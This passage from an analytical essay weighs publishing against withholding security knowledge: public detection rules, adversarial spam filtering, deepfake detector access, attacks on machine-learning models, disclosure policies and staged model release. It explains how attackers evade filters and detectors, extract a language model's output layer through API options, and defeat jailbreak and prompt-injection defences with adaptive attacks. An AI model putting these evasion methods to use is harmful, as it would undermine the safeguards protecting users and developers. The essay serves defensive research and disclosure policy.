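A rule can also miss some ways of carrying out an attack entirely. An intruder who wants a program to run every night can schedule it by typing a command, using a script or editing Windows's settings directly. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) introduces a MITRE tool that counts how many of these routes a set of rules detects. If a technique has eight known routes and the rules detect two, coverage is 2/8, though many teams would colour the whole technique green on their charts to mark it as covered. The tool also scores how hard each sign of an attack is to avoid leaving and how well it distinguishes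 attacks from ordinary activity.

Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024), in *Summiting the Pyramid*, give a method for writing rules that survive publication better:

1. Find signs that appear whichever route the attacker takes.
2. Choose the ones most specific to attacks, giving priority to those that are hard to avoid.
3. Remove false alarms with exceptions that an attacker cannot easily imitate.

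The last step matters a great deal when the rule is public. Suppose the hospital's X-ray software harmlessly writes Parcel files with wrong lengths. If the rule ignores every file whose name starts with "xray", attackers will use that name. It is safer to ignore only files carrying the software maker's digital signature, because attackers would then have to steal the maker's key.

Users of public rules often ask for such exceptions. Virkud and colleagues find that Sigma's maintainers keep adjusting rules in response to complaints about false alarms. They also report outside contributions that made a rule easier to evade, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal. Public scrutiny can therefore reduce a rule's false alarms while making it easier to evade.

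Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, traced the histories of 6,859 rules in Sigma and a collection run by the software company Splunk. For about 56% of the rules, maintainers had at least once changed what the rule detects. Among those rules, the median time to the first such change was 61 days in Sigma and 147 in Splunk's collection. Between a quarter and a third of rules alternated between catching more attacks and raising fewer false alarms.

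The histories suggest that publishing a rule commits somebody to maintaining it, though they do not show how many changes responded to evasion by attackers. Suppose attackers need 20 days to get round a public rule, which cuts its catch rate from 90% to 40%. Its catch rate before the repair averages 56% if the maintainers repair it on day 61, and 73% if they repair it on day 30. The repair also has to reach every copy, and Virkud and colleagues found that rules come to differ as they move between Sigma and commercial products.

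AI could speed up the work of both defenders and attackers. In *From Texts to Rules*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues work on having language models write Sigma rules from attack reports. An attacker could ask a model to rewrite a command until a public rule misses it, which takes no skill when the rule is only a list of words.

### Noticing that a rule has stopped working

If a published detection rule stops raising alarms, attackers may have gone away or may have learned to avoid it. Rerunning the original attack will not show which, because the rule's author wrote it to catch that attack. *Part 13* (2024), from a series by the security firm SpecterOps, contrasts a Sigma rule tied to the details of one tool with another that looks for the tool's behaviour. Both could pass a test that used only that tool, so a better test would try several tools and several routes to the same result.

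Such tests show what the rule can catch. To learn what the public rule misses in practice, a team can keep a second rule secret and compare the two. If the secret rule catches 50 attacks in a month and the public one also flags 45 of them, the public rule catches about 90% of attacks. If the overlap later falls to 20 of 50, attackers have adapted. The estimate will be too high if both rules look for similar things, since an attacker who avoids one will tend to avoid the other.

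Uetz's colleagues at the German research organisation Fraunhofer built AMIDES, a system that learns from a set of detection rules and flags activity that closely resembles what the rules describe without matching it. It also identifies the rule that the attacker has probably evaded. In tests on data from a German government agency, it found 70% of evasion attempts without raising a false alarm.

Replaying old attacks is a poor way to choose between rules. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules*, by Jiang, Oo and colleagues, shows this for the related decision of which flaws to patch first. In their simulated game, at one level of attackers' costs, one policy is better by 3.0% of the original losses when past attacks are replayed, but the other is better by 4.7% when attackers can respond to the policy. A detection rule could likewise score well against last year's attacks because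 nobody had yet tried to avoid it.

### Classifiers that expect an opponent

Many detectors are trained classifiers, programs that learn from examples to tell harmless messages or files from malicious ones. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues model the contest between such a filter and a spammer. The filter scores each word by how typical it is of spam and blocks a message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer knows all the scores. In the simplest version, each added word lowers the spammer's payoff by 1 and getting a message through raises it by 20, so the spammer looks for the fewest words that bring the total below the threshold.

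Suppose a message scores 5 points over the filter's threshold. Adding "syntax" or "phonology" lowers the score by 2 each, and adding "seminar" lowers it by 1.5. The sender can get the message through by adding all three words, which lowers the score by 5.5.

The filter can reply by working through the spammer's calculation. Let A(x) be the message the spammer would send in place of x. When a message x′ arrives, the filter estimates how likely a spammer is to have sent it:

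P(x′ sent | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every x for which A(x) = x′

A message just under the threshold with three words of linguistics in it now looks suspicious, because a spammer would stop there.

Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages at first and all 481 once the spammer could add words. An improved filter, designed to anticipate the added words, missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the improved filter missed 164.

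The model assumes the spammer does not know about the improved filter, so it gives little evidence that a good filter would still work once spammers had read it. The spammer tailors each message to the old filter, and the new one detects the tailoring. The result therefore applies to spammers who know only the old filter and lose something with each change they make to a message.

When both sides kept adapting, the filter's performance alternated between two levels rather than reaching an equilibrium. Words that spammers had added to make their messages look innocent began to look suspicious, so the spammers stopped using them. The words then looked innocent again, and the spammers returned to them.

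Spammers may not need a published copy of the filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek say it is unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the filter perfectly, but they give efficient methods for learning enough about a hidden filter to evade it. The methods work for filters that add up scores, like the one above.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, start from the assumption that attackers will see the filter. Its owner commits to a set of weights w, and the senders then choose whichever changes to their messages, D, suit them best. If R(w) is the set of their best replies and C(w, D) is the owner's cost, the owner chooses

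the w that minimises the largest C(w, D) for any D in R(w)

The game is not zero-sum, because a spammer wants to make money and does not care whether the filter also blocks legitimate mail. Planning for an enemy who wants to do the filter's owner as much harm as possible would therefore be too pessimistic. Changing a message also has a downside for the sender, which the model treats as a penalty. When the penalty was low, the model's senders added about 15 words to each spam message and deleted about 18. When it was very high, they added less than one word per message on average and deleted less than one.

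Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on old email and tested them on later messages from four collections. Their best version, which assumes that senders see the filter before they act, was significantly better than a standard classifier in 69 comparisons and worse in 6. Compared with a model in which the filter's owner and the senders choose at the same time, it was better in 16 and worse in 14. Preparing for an opponent clearly helped, but assuming that the opponent had already seen the filter added very little. The test was indirect, since the people who sent those emails had never seen these filters.

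The Stackelberg model suits a platform whose filter outsiders can test freely, and it also suits a finder who plans to publish. Preparing for publication may reduce accuracy while the method is still secret. Suppose an ordinary filter catches 90% of attacks while it is secret and 40% once attackers know how it works, and a sturdier filter catches 75% and 60%. The sturdier filter is better if attackers have more than a 43% chance of learning how the filter works.

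### When hiding the rule hurts its owner

A bank screening loan applicants also faces people who try to pass its test, but it wants many of them to succeed. Suppose it wants to lend to everyone with a true credit score of at least 50. Applicants can raise their scores by up to 10 points with tricks such as opening extra credit cards, and raising them further is not worth the effort. The bank expects this and requires a score of 60. If it publishes this threshold, everyone between 50 and 60 raises their score to 60 and gets a loan, nobody below 50 does, and the bank makes no mistakes.

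Suppose the bank hides the bar, and applicants guess from their friends' results that it is 57. People below 57 raise their scores only to 57, and people at 58 think they already qualify. The bank turns them all down. If a fifth of applicants have true scores between 50 and 60, the error rate rises from zero to 20%, although the guess was only 3 points too low. A guess of 63 causes fewer errors, because only people with true scores between 50 and 53 give up.

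In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) call this increase the price of opacity. It is the error rate when people respond to their guess at the rule, minus the error rate when they respond to the rule itself. They prove that the price is positive if hiding the rule changes the decision for more than twice as many people as the public rule misclassifies. Suppose the public rule is wrong about 4% of people, and hiding it changes the decision for 10%. At most 4 of those 10 percentage points can be corrections, so at least 6 are new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 2 points.

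They also simulated applicants' responses using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending site. Keeping the rule secret raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few past decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had few decisions to learn from, the secret rule turned down about half of the creditworthy applicants whom a public rule would have approved. People with few contacts on the site would suffer most.

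Ghalme and colleagues' result depends on the bank designing its rule for applicants who know it and then hiding it anyway. If applicants knew nothing about the rule and left their scores alone, the bank could set a hidden bar of 50 and make no mistakes. A bank that could predict applicants' guesses could also adjust the bar, but hiding the rule makes those guesses hard to predict. The price of opacity can also be negative, when wrong guesses keep out people who should not get loans.

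The model fits loan applicants, and perhaps honest businesses that want to keep their newsletters out of spam folders, but not malware authors, because defenders don't want to let any of them through. A fraud filter has to deal with both honest customers and thieves. Its owner can tell customers how to prove who they are while hiding the signs used to detect thieves. If customers who appeal keep turning out to be honest, the owner is probably hiding too much.

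### Deepfakes and graded access

Deepfakes are realistic images, audio or video that AI has made or altered, and their detectors are hard to place in the coverage calculation. A social network sees everything its users upload, so it gains from keeping its detector secret. But journalists, courts and human rights groups are scattered around the world and can use only the detectors that somebody gives them. For *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) consulted ten people from newsrooms, technology companies and human rights work about this conflict. The dilemma is that a detector becomes easier to evade as more people gain access to it. The paper describes five levels of access, from most open to most closed.

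| Who has access | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the trained detector | Train a generator until the detector misses its fakes |
| Anyone can submit files without limit | Keep altering a fake until one version passes |
| Anyone can read the design but not run the trained detector | Train a similar one, given enough data, skill and computing power |
| Approved users can submit a limited number of files | Steal a user's password and test a few fakes |
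| One organisation keeps it secret | Try new kinds of fake that it was not trained to recognise |

Limiting the number of times an attacker can test altered versions against a detector can greatly reduce the chance of evasion. If the detector misses one altered version in a thousand, an attacker with unlimited attempts will need about 1,000 on average. An attacker limited to 50 attempts has a 5% chance of success, but one who can open 20 accounts with 50 attempts each has a 63% chance. The effectiveness of a limit therefore depends on the checks on who can open an account.

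Keeping a weak detector secret does not make it reliable. In a 2020 competition run by Facebook, the entry that did best on the company's own test videos was right about 83% of the time on those, but only 57% of the time on videos from real users. The best result on real users' videos was 65%, when guessing would score 50%. A detector's flags are even less reliable when fakes are rare. If one video in 10,000 is fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine videos, fewer than one in a hundred of the videos it flags will be fake.

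Leibowicz and colleagues recommend giving different groups detectors of different strengths. A few trusted organisations would share the strongest. Charities that support journalists would offer a weaker one, limit its use, and refer the most dangerous cases to the strongest. The approach needs money for training and vetting, without which people in poorer countries could end up with no detector at all. Too much secrecy would also discourage research, and detectors would fall behind the generators.

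Using a secret detector and a weaker public one together can prevent more harm than using either alone. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the harm from deepfakes happens on one platform and half elsewhere. A secret detector that catches 90% of fakes on the platform prevents 45% of the total harm. A public detector that catches 40% of fakes, and that 60% of people elsewhere use, prevents 32% if the platform uses it too. Using the secret detector on the platform and the public one elsewhere prevents 57%. Attackers may learn from the public detector how to beat the secret one, but releasing the public detector would do more harm than good only if the secret detector's catch rate fell below 66%.

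Acting on a detector's results reveals information about it, even if the detector itself is secret. If a platform removes a fake at once, the person who made it knows which version failed and can try another. Waiting, or using the detector only to count fakes, reveals less but leaves the fakes online for longer. Leibowicz and colleagues therefore suggest saving the best detectors for the cases that matter most. They also suggest that popular editing apps add a hidden mark to whatever they generate. A school bully using a phone app probably could not avoid the mark, though a government's own engineers could.

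The paper describes the state of detection at the end of 2020, and its advice depends on how quickly attackers adapt to a released detector. An owner can measure this by keeping a second detector private and running both on new fakes. If the public detector gets worse while the private one does not, attackers have probably adapted to the release. If both get worse, generators have probably improved, and withdrawing the public version would only leave journalists without it.

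## Publishing attacks on machine learning models

The case for publication fits Parcel's flaw because a patch removes the flaw completely. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that disclosing software flaws often favours defence for similar reasons, but that AI researchers cannot assume the same about their own work. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, and many machines then install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a software flaw themselves, since that is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

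Shevlane and Dafoe wrote during a dispute over publishing programs that generate realistic text. Both sides had borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its gradual release of the GPT-2 model an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Some researchers who immediately published similar models replied that secrecy is a poor defence and that defenders need to study the threat.

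Vulnerabilities in other fields have no easy patch. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and knew of no complete remedy except giving up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe also consider research on uranium enrichment. Publishing it in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone build a better shelter.

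### From factors to questions

In their framework, the harm from a publication depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The benefit depends on the same two things for defenders, and on how many more people would start working on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

Publication most helps attackers who can use a discovery but could not make it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose that of 1,000 attackers, 10 could find an attack themselves, another 190 could carry it out after reading a paper, and the remaining 800 would need a finished tool. Publishing the paper gives the attack to 190 more attackers, and publishing the tool gives it to 990. The difference shrinks if an AI model can turn the paper into a tool.

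Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers decide whether to publish by asking what choice they would want the whole field to make. This leaves out an argument researchers often make, that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it. If five teams find the same attack and each publishes because it expects the others to, the attack becomes public sooner than if all five had withheld it. This reasoning is a good way to choose a rule for a field, but it is less helpful to a single finder who knows that a rival's paper comes out on Friday, because withholding the attack after that would not protect anyone.

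Their main worry was AI as a weapon. Criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive over the telephone, and no one can patch the habit of trusting a familiar voice. An attack on a model is often easier to deal with, because the model has an owner who can change it. Their pessimism therefore does not carry over automatically to attacks on models, but their factors do. For someone who has found such an attack, they suggest five questions:

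1. Is there a specific fix, or only a general weakness that nobody knows how to remove?
2. How fast would the fix reach users?
3. Does the attack work on other models?
4. Has the developer released the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training? Anyone who has them can run the model, and the developer cannot recall them.
5. Would attackers find the attack anyway?

### A malware detector and a video game

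In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security firm Skylight Cyber announced a way to bypass Cylance's malware detector, a trained classifier that gave each file a score. They noticed that the classifier was biased in favour of a particular video game, and found that adding text from the game to a malicious file usually made the detector treat the file as harmless. By their account, this worked on almost 90% of a sample of 384 malicious files.

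Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal but had a specific fix within days. It corrected the scoring on its own servers and said an update for customers' machines would follow. The announcement of the bypass came before the fix, so warning Cylance privately and waiting briefly would have denied attackers an easy method, with little downside for anyone.

Publishing the general weakness behind the bypass, by contrast, gave away little. Spammers had known for years that a classifier that adds up evidence can let harmless material outweigh harmful material. Other detectors had the same weakness, and attackers could test files on their own copy of the product without Cylance noticing. The game's name was the part that was valuable to attackers and that Cylance could quickly make useless.

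### A stolen layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted precise information from models that OpenAI kept on its own servers. A language model ends its calculation by turning a list of h internal numbers into a score for every word or piece of a word that could come next:

scores = W × g(p)

Here p is the text the user sends, g(p) is the list of h numbers, and W is a large matrix of weights. There may be 100,000 scores, but h is only a few thousand, so the scores cannot vary freely. If h were 3, every answer would be a mixture of the same three lists of scores, so a fourth answer would usually add nothing new. An attacker can therefore find h by counting the answers that add something new. The attacker can also recover W from the answers, except for a mathematical rearrangement that the attacker cannot undo.

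Carlini and colleagues recovered this matrix for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and learned that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found h for the more recent gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its matrix would cost under $2,000.

The attack relied on two options in the interface customers use to send queries. One showed the probabilities of likely next words, and the other let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen words. Using both together made the attack ten times cheaper, so a vendor could forbid customers to combine them. Removing the second option would give stronger protection but break honest uses of it. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces. Every query goes through the vendor's servers, so the changes protected the models at once, and customers didn't have to install anything.

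Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission before extracting the matrices and deleted the data afterwards. They told every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several others in case a variant of the attack worked on them. They then published the method but, at OpenAI's request, withheld the size of gpt-3.5-turbo. Another team had independently found the same weakness at about the same time, and Carlini and colleagues took this as a sign that attackers would probably find it too. One case is not enough to estimate how often attacks are rediscovered, but it does make a long silence harder to defend.

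Coordinated disclosure worked well here partly because little was at stake. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. If someone extended the attack to a whole model, closing the interface would stop further theft but not recover copies attackers had already made.

### Safeguards with no complete fix

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, and often add filters that check inputs or outputs. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past these safeguards. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past all 12 defences they tested against these two kinds of attack.

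A developer can often block a particular jailbreak quickly, but a variation may still work, and the same attack may work on competitors' models. How much a fix protects people also depends on who is running the model. An unpatched copy of Parcel endangers its user, who therefore has a reason to update. With a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and has every reason to keep the old version. A developer that hosts its model can replace it for everyone, but one that has released the weights cannot. Prompt injection is closer to the Parcel case, because the person running the model is the victim.

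Suppose an attack has no fix and the model will stay in use for another year. Publishing the attack gives attackers the full 365 days to use it. In the earlier comparison, publishing Parcel's flaw gave them only 30, after which users installed a patch. If the attack is kept secret and attackers would rediscover it at a rate of 2 per year, they have 207 days on average to use it. At a rate of once every 19 days, they have 346. Publication is always worse by this measure, but the difference shrinks as rediscovery speeds up.

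The case for publishing must then rest on what people do with the warning. Suppose 100 hospitals plan to let an AI assistant read incoming messages and send out patient records, because they trust a defence against prompt injection. Attackers would succeed at half of them. A public demonstration of the attack raises that to 90% at any hospital that goes ahead, but persuades 80 hospitals to keep the assistant away from the records. Attackers then succeed at 18 hospitals instead of 50. Publication reduces the number of thefts if more than 44 hospitals change their plans, although those hospitals lose the benefits of giving the assistant access.

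Hospitals can protect themselves this way because they control the system at risk. If a jailbreak makes a model help with fraud, the victims may never have used the model, and they can do little with a warning. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly note that "let the users decide for themselves" sounds less generous when users have no good options. A finder therefore has a better case for publishing an unfixable prompt injection than an unfixable jailbreak that helps people harm others.

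### Why researchers attack proposed defences

Researchers also publish attacks on defences that others have only just proposed. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) write in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that such papers were once controversial in computer security but are now common at its conferences. A good attack paper is expected to show that the defence failed, explain why, and describe how to do better.

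Publishing an attack on a proposed defence usually does little harm, because few people depend on the defence yet. The benefit can be large if the attack stops a company from relying on the defence. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their methods, but argue that keeping them private would be more dangerous, because people would deploy defences that only look strong. The hospital example supports this argument if readers act on the result. The argument is weaker for defences already in use. One of the 12 defences was a commercial Google product, whose customers would face better-informed attackers until the customers changed their systems.

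### Defences tested against yesterday's attacks

Much of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. A change too slight for a person to notice can make the classifier label a photo of a dog as a lorry. An attacker who knows the classifier can calculate its gradient, which shows how each small change to the image would affect the answer, and repeatedly make the most damaging one.

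*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker, deliberately or by accident. The classifiers still made mistakes, but the mistakes were harder to find. Athalye and colleagues estimated the gradient in other ways and defeated six of these defences completely and the seventh partially.

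The designers of one defence reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero. Another defence changed how the classifier represented colours. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacks against itself, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave 47% accuracy under attack, so adding the colour change seems to have made the classifier weaker.

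By 2020, designers knew that they should test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are made with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past 13 defences whose designers had tried to test them this way. No single strategy would have worked against all 13. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 defences for language models. Designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded against most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

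These totals do not show what share of all defences would fail, because researchers may choose to attack the ones that look weak. The 2018 study is less open to this objection because it covered every defence at the conference that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge, apart from those with mathematical proofs. Both defences that survived used forms of adversarial training.

Testing a defence against a fixed list of old attacks gives the defender an unfair advantage, because the defender moves second. The invented figures below show the share of attacks that succeed.

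| | Attack known before the design | Attack written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 1% | 95% |
| Defence B | 20% | 30% |

Defence A looks much better than defence B when both are tested on the old attack. But once the owner has committed to a defence, an attacker can choose the best attack against it, which succeeds 95% of the time against A and 30% against B. The owner should therefore choose B in this Stackelberg game. Publishing only the results for the old attack would steer people towards A.

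Persistence also matters, as it did for deepfake detectors. The average success rate per attempt can be low while nearly every determined attacker succeeds.

Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as safe only if every attack tried on it fails. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half the images and a second fools it on the other half. Testing with either attack alone would give 50% accuracy, but an attacker could use both to fool the classifier on every image.

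Even a thorough test can miss attacks that work. On some of the defences in the 2025 study, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human competitors, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that people could not automate adaptive attacks, but AI agents now do part of this work. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds to test whether models would reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

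That result supports putting some protection outside the model, but a secret is unusually easy to filter because developers can specify in advance what the program should look for, whereas nobody can list every harmful answer. Adaptive testing remains limited for agents that browse the web, according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026). *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that no defence against adversarial examples yet combines practical strength, mathematical guarantees and scalability.

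Someone who proposes a defence should therefore publish enough for others to attack it properly. Athalye and colleagues ask for precise claims, such as a classifier's accuracy against an attacker who knows everything about the defence but can only make changes to an image below a stated size. They also recommend releasing the code and the trained model. Releasing them helps real attackers too, but users need to know if a defence fails as soon as attackers read its code before they depend on it.

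### Which flaws deserve a private warning

In its August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats two kinds of flaw differently. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable, meaningfully help malicious people cause near-term harm, and have a specific fix that the developer can feasibly make. Transluce will generally tell the developer about a vulnerability first, then publish it within 60 days unless both sides agree to wait longer. It may also warn other developers whose models seem likely to share the vulnerability.

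Most other problems count as behavioural flaws, such as flattering users, manipulating them or handling a mental health crisis badly. Transluce decides case by case whether to give developers advance notice of these flaws. It considers whether the developers could and would fix the flaw before publication, and whether keeping it secret until then would protect the public.

This division follows from the deadline game. Delaying publication is useful if the developer can fix the flaw in the meantime and if publishing early would help attackers. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to depressed users, publishing the problem helps criminals very little, while parents and doctors can act on it immediately. Waiting 60 days for a fix that might take years of research would mainly protect the developer's reputation.

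Severe jailbreaks fit the division less well. Transluce counts a few of them as security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of forbidden request. But its definition of a vulnerability requires a specific fix, and the tests of 2025 suggest that developers can often block a particular attack without removing the weakness behind it. The policy works best if blocking the reported attack counts as the fix. Publication after 60 days would then not mean that the model is safe from similar attacks.

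Transluce may give a developer some examples of an attack and hold others back to check the repair. Suppose it has 100 examples and sends 70. If the updated model resists all 70 but only 10 of the other 30, the developer has probably fixed those examples but not the underlying flaw. Testing only on the 70 would have made the repair look perfect, and would have been the same mistake as testing a defence only on attacks its designer has seen.

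Transluce may also withhold details whose publication would mainly help attackers, especially when a model's weights are public and nobody can patch every copy. It can still describe the general risk, so that people choosing a model know about it. A developer that retaliates against researchers may get no advance notice, which gives developers a reason to cooperate. Withholding notice harms users as well as the developer, as happens when embargo members exclude a company that leaked.

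### Getting a report to every affected developer

Even someone who finds a flaw and wants to warn developers privately may not know how. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and people often posted jailbreaks on social media instead. Longpre and colleagues consider AI flaw reporting "decades behind" software flaw reporting.

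In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed standard reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone affected. FLARE-AI is a tool for the reporting part of that plan. It accepts reports of every kind of flaw. Reporters must answer six questions, and further questions appear only when they are relevant. They can then download the finished report or send it to the developers, public agencies and databases they choose.

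A single reporting form could make a large difference when an attack works on several models. Suppose an attack affects five developers, and after each separate report the finder has a 50% chance of giving up. On average, fewer than two of the five will hear of it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so the rest would probably remain vulnerable.

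A report sent to everyone, like a large embargo, can be leaked by any recipient. A finder should start with the developers who can fix the flaw and add public databases later. A shared release date matters less than it did for PHP, because repairing a hosted model does not give attackers a patch to study. Longpre and colleagues also recognise that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, and FLARE-AI does not store reports by default. They have tested FLARE-AI with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

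Some developers pay for reports of attacks. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as biological weapons. Such programmes can exclude some kinds of attack. Google divides prompt attacks into four categories, accepts three in its reward programme, and sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere.

Buying jailbreaks one at a time is a poor way to eliminate them. If a model has 1,000 equally easy jailbreaks and the developer buys and blocks 20, an attacker who searches at random will hit a blocked one only 2% of the time. The developer gains more if the 20 reveal a common cause. Offering a prize also helps the developer judge how strong its safeguards are. They are probably weak if somebody wins in an afternoon, even if the developer then blocks that jailbreak, and stronger if many capable people try for a month and fail. But if the rules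 forbid the winner to publish, users and other developers learn nothing from either result.

The finder of an attack probably told too few developers if attackers later use the published method on models whose owners never received a report. Delaying publication was probably a mistake if, during the delay, the developer changed nothing and strangers posted the same attack. When an attack has no fix, the best sign that publication was worthwhile is that organisations limited what their AI systems could do.

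### The case for keeping models secret

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, design or training. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons, since a model is easier to attack when attackers know more about it. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* cites the paper by Hall, Mundahl and Park on such arguments.

Hall and colleagues accept secrecy as an extra obstacle but, like critics of closed software, object to making it the main protection. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and some developers have told researchers to remove parts of their findings. Hall and colleagues compare this with the hostility people once faced for reporting software flaws.

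Hall and colleagues also describe ways in which AI is harder to open to outside scrutiny. Outsiders may need the training data to understand a model's behaviour, but the data may be private. If a model repeats somebody's personal information, it is unclear whether the finder should tell the developer, the owner of the data or the person concerned. If a developer publishes the measures it trains a model to improve, this can encourage people to game them. They know of no good parallel in security for a system that becomes less useful when its owner reveals how it works, but detection rules seem fairly close.

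Hall and colleagues discuss misuse by comparing AI with encrypted messaging, which criminals use but which also protects journalists and dissidents. They say the right answer depends on the context. The comparison is convincing for research that helps people protect themselves, but much less convincing for a model that would help someone make a dangerous virus, because defenders may have no quick remedy. Hall and colleagues also note that others have suggested biosecurity as a better comparison for AI, since flaws in both are hard to fix.

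The case for secrecy is stronger for a model's weights. Weights are a poor secret by Kerckhoffs's standard, since replacing them may mean training a new model. But publishing them can't be undone, and it gives every attacker a copy to study in private. A developer can reasonably keep the weights secret while describing its safeguards well enough for outsiders to test them. Athalye and colleagues similarly allow a defence to rely on secret weights, but say that any convincing test should assume the attacker knows the model's design and training method and can send it queries.

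Some facts about a model are not worth much effort to hide. For example, any customer could have paid to learn h, the number that Carlini and colleagues recovered, so a developer could not safely have based its security on keeping h secret.

Developers can do some of the testing privately. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google's researchers attacked their own defences with full knowledge of them, "to avoid security through obscurity". This is much better than using a fixed list of attacks. But outside testers are still needed, because the designers of the thirteen defences that failed in 2020 had also tried to break their own work.

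A developer could measure how much secrecy protects its model by hiring two equally skilled teams to attack it. One team would get a full description of the safeguards, and the other would get only an ordinary customer's access. If both succeed within a week, hiding the safeguards delays attackers very little and keeps useful information from researchers. If the uninformed team needs six months longer, secrecy delays attackers substantially, and the developer should use that time to fix the weaknesses the informed team found.

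## Timing the release of an AI model that attackers and defenders can both use

Dunn had one flaw to disclose, but a lab (a company that trains AI models) may have a model that can find thousands, most of which nobody has looked for yet. The lab cannot warn Parcel's vendor about a flaw that nobody has yet used the model to find. But it can decide who may use the model and when, which largely determines the capability gap between defenders and attackers.

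A lab can release the model to everyone at once, give it to defenders first, or withhold it from both sides. OpenAI set an early precedent for a course between immediate full release and withholding in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in progressively larger versions. The safety frameworks that labs have written since deal mostly with whether to release a dangerous model. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues ask instead how long a head start defenders should get.

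### A race with unequal steps

In one Stackelberg game, an AI lab commits to a window of W weeks in which defenders have its new model and attackers have only the previous one. When the window closes, attackers get the new model too. If W is zero, everybody gets it on the same day.

A defender then tries to patch a few flaws while an attacker tries to exploit them, over 48 weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and release it, after which users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can skip the search by working backwards from a released patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better AI model makes each attempt more likely to succeed. A working exploit does 1 unit of damage a week, multiplied by the share of users who have not installed the patch.

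Backward induction solves the game by starting from the end. Suppose two weeks remain, the attacker has found a flaw and no patch will arrive in time. If the attacker has a 26% chance per week of building an exploit, the expected damage is 0.26 units, because success this week leaves one week to use it. With three weeks left, success in the first week leaves two weeks of damage and failure leads to the two-week case, so the expected damage is 0.26 × 2 + 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.71. Repeating the calculation for every week and every stage of both sides' progress, with each side choosing its best action, gives the value of the whole game.

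The lab does this for each possible window and chooses the one with the highest payoff:

lab's payoff = defender's welfare − c × weeks for which attackers lack the model

The defender's welfare is minus the sum of the damage and a small penalty for each step attempted. The lab loses c for each week of delay. If it withholds the model from both sides, it loses c for each of the 48 weeks and gives defenders no advantage.

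### When both sides improve equally

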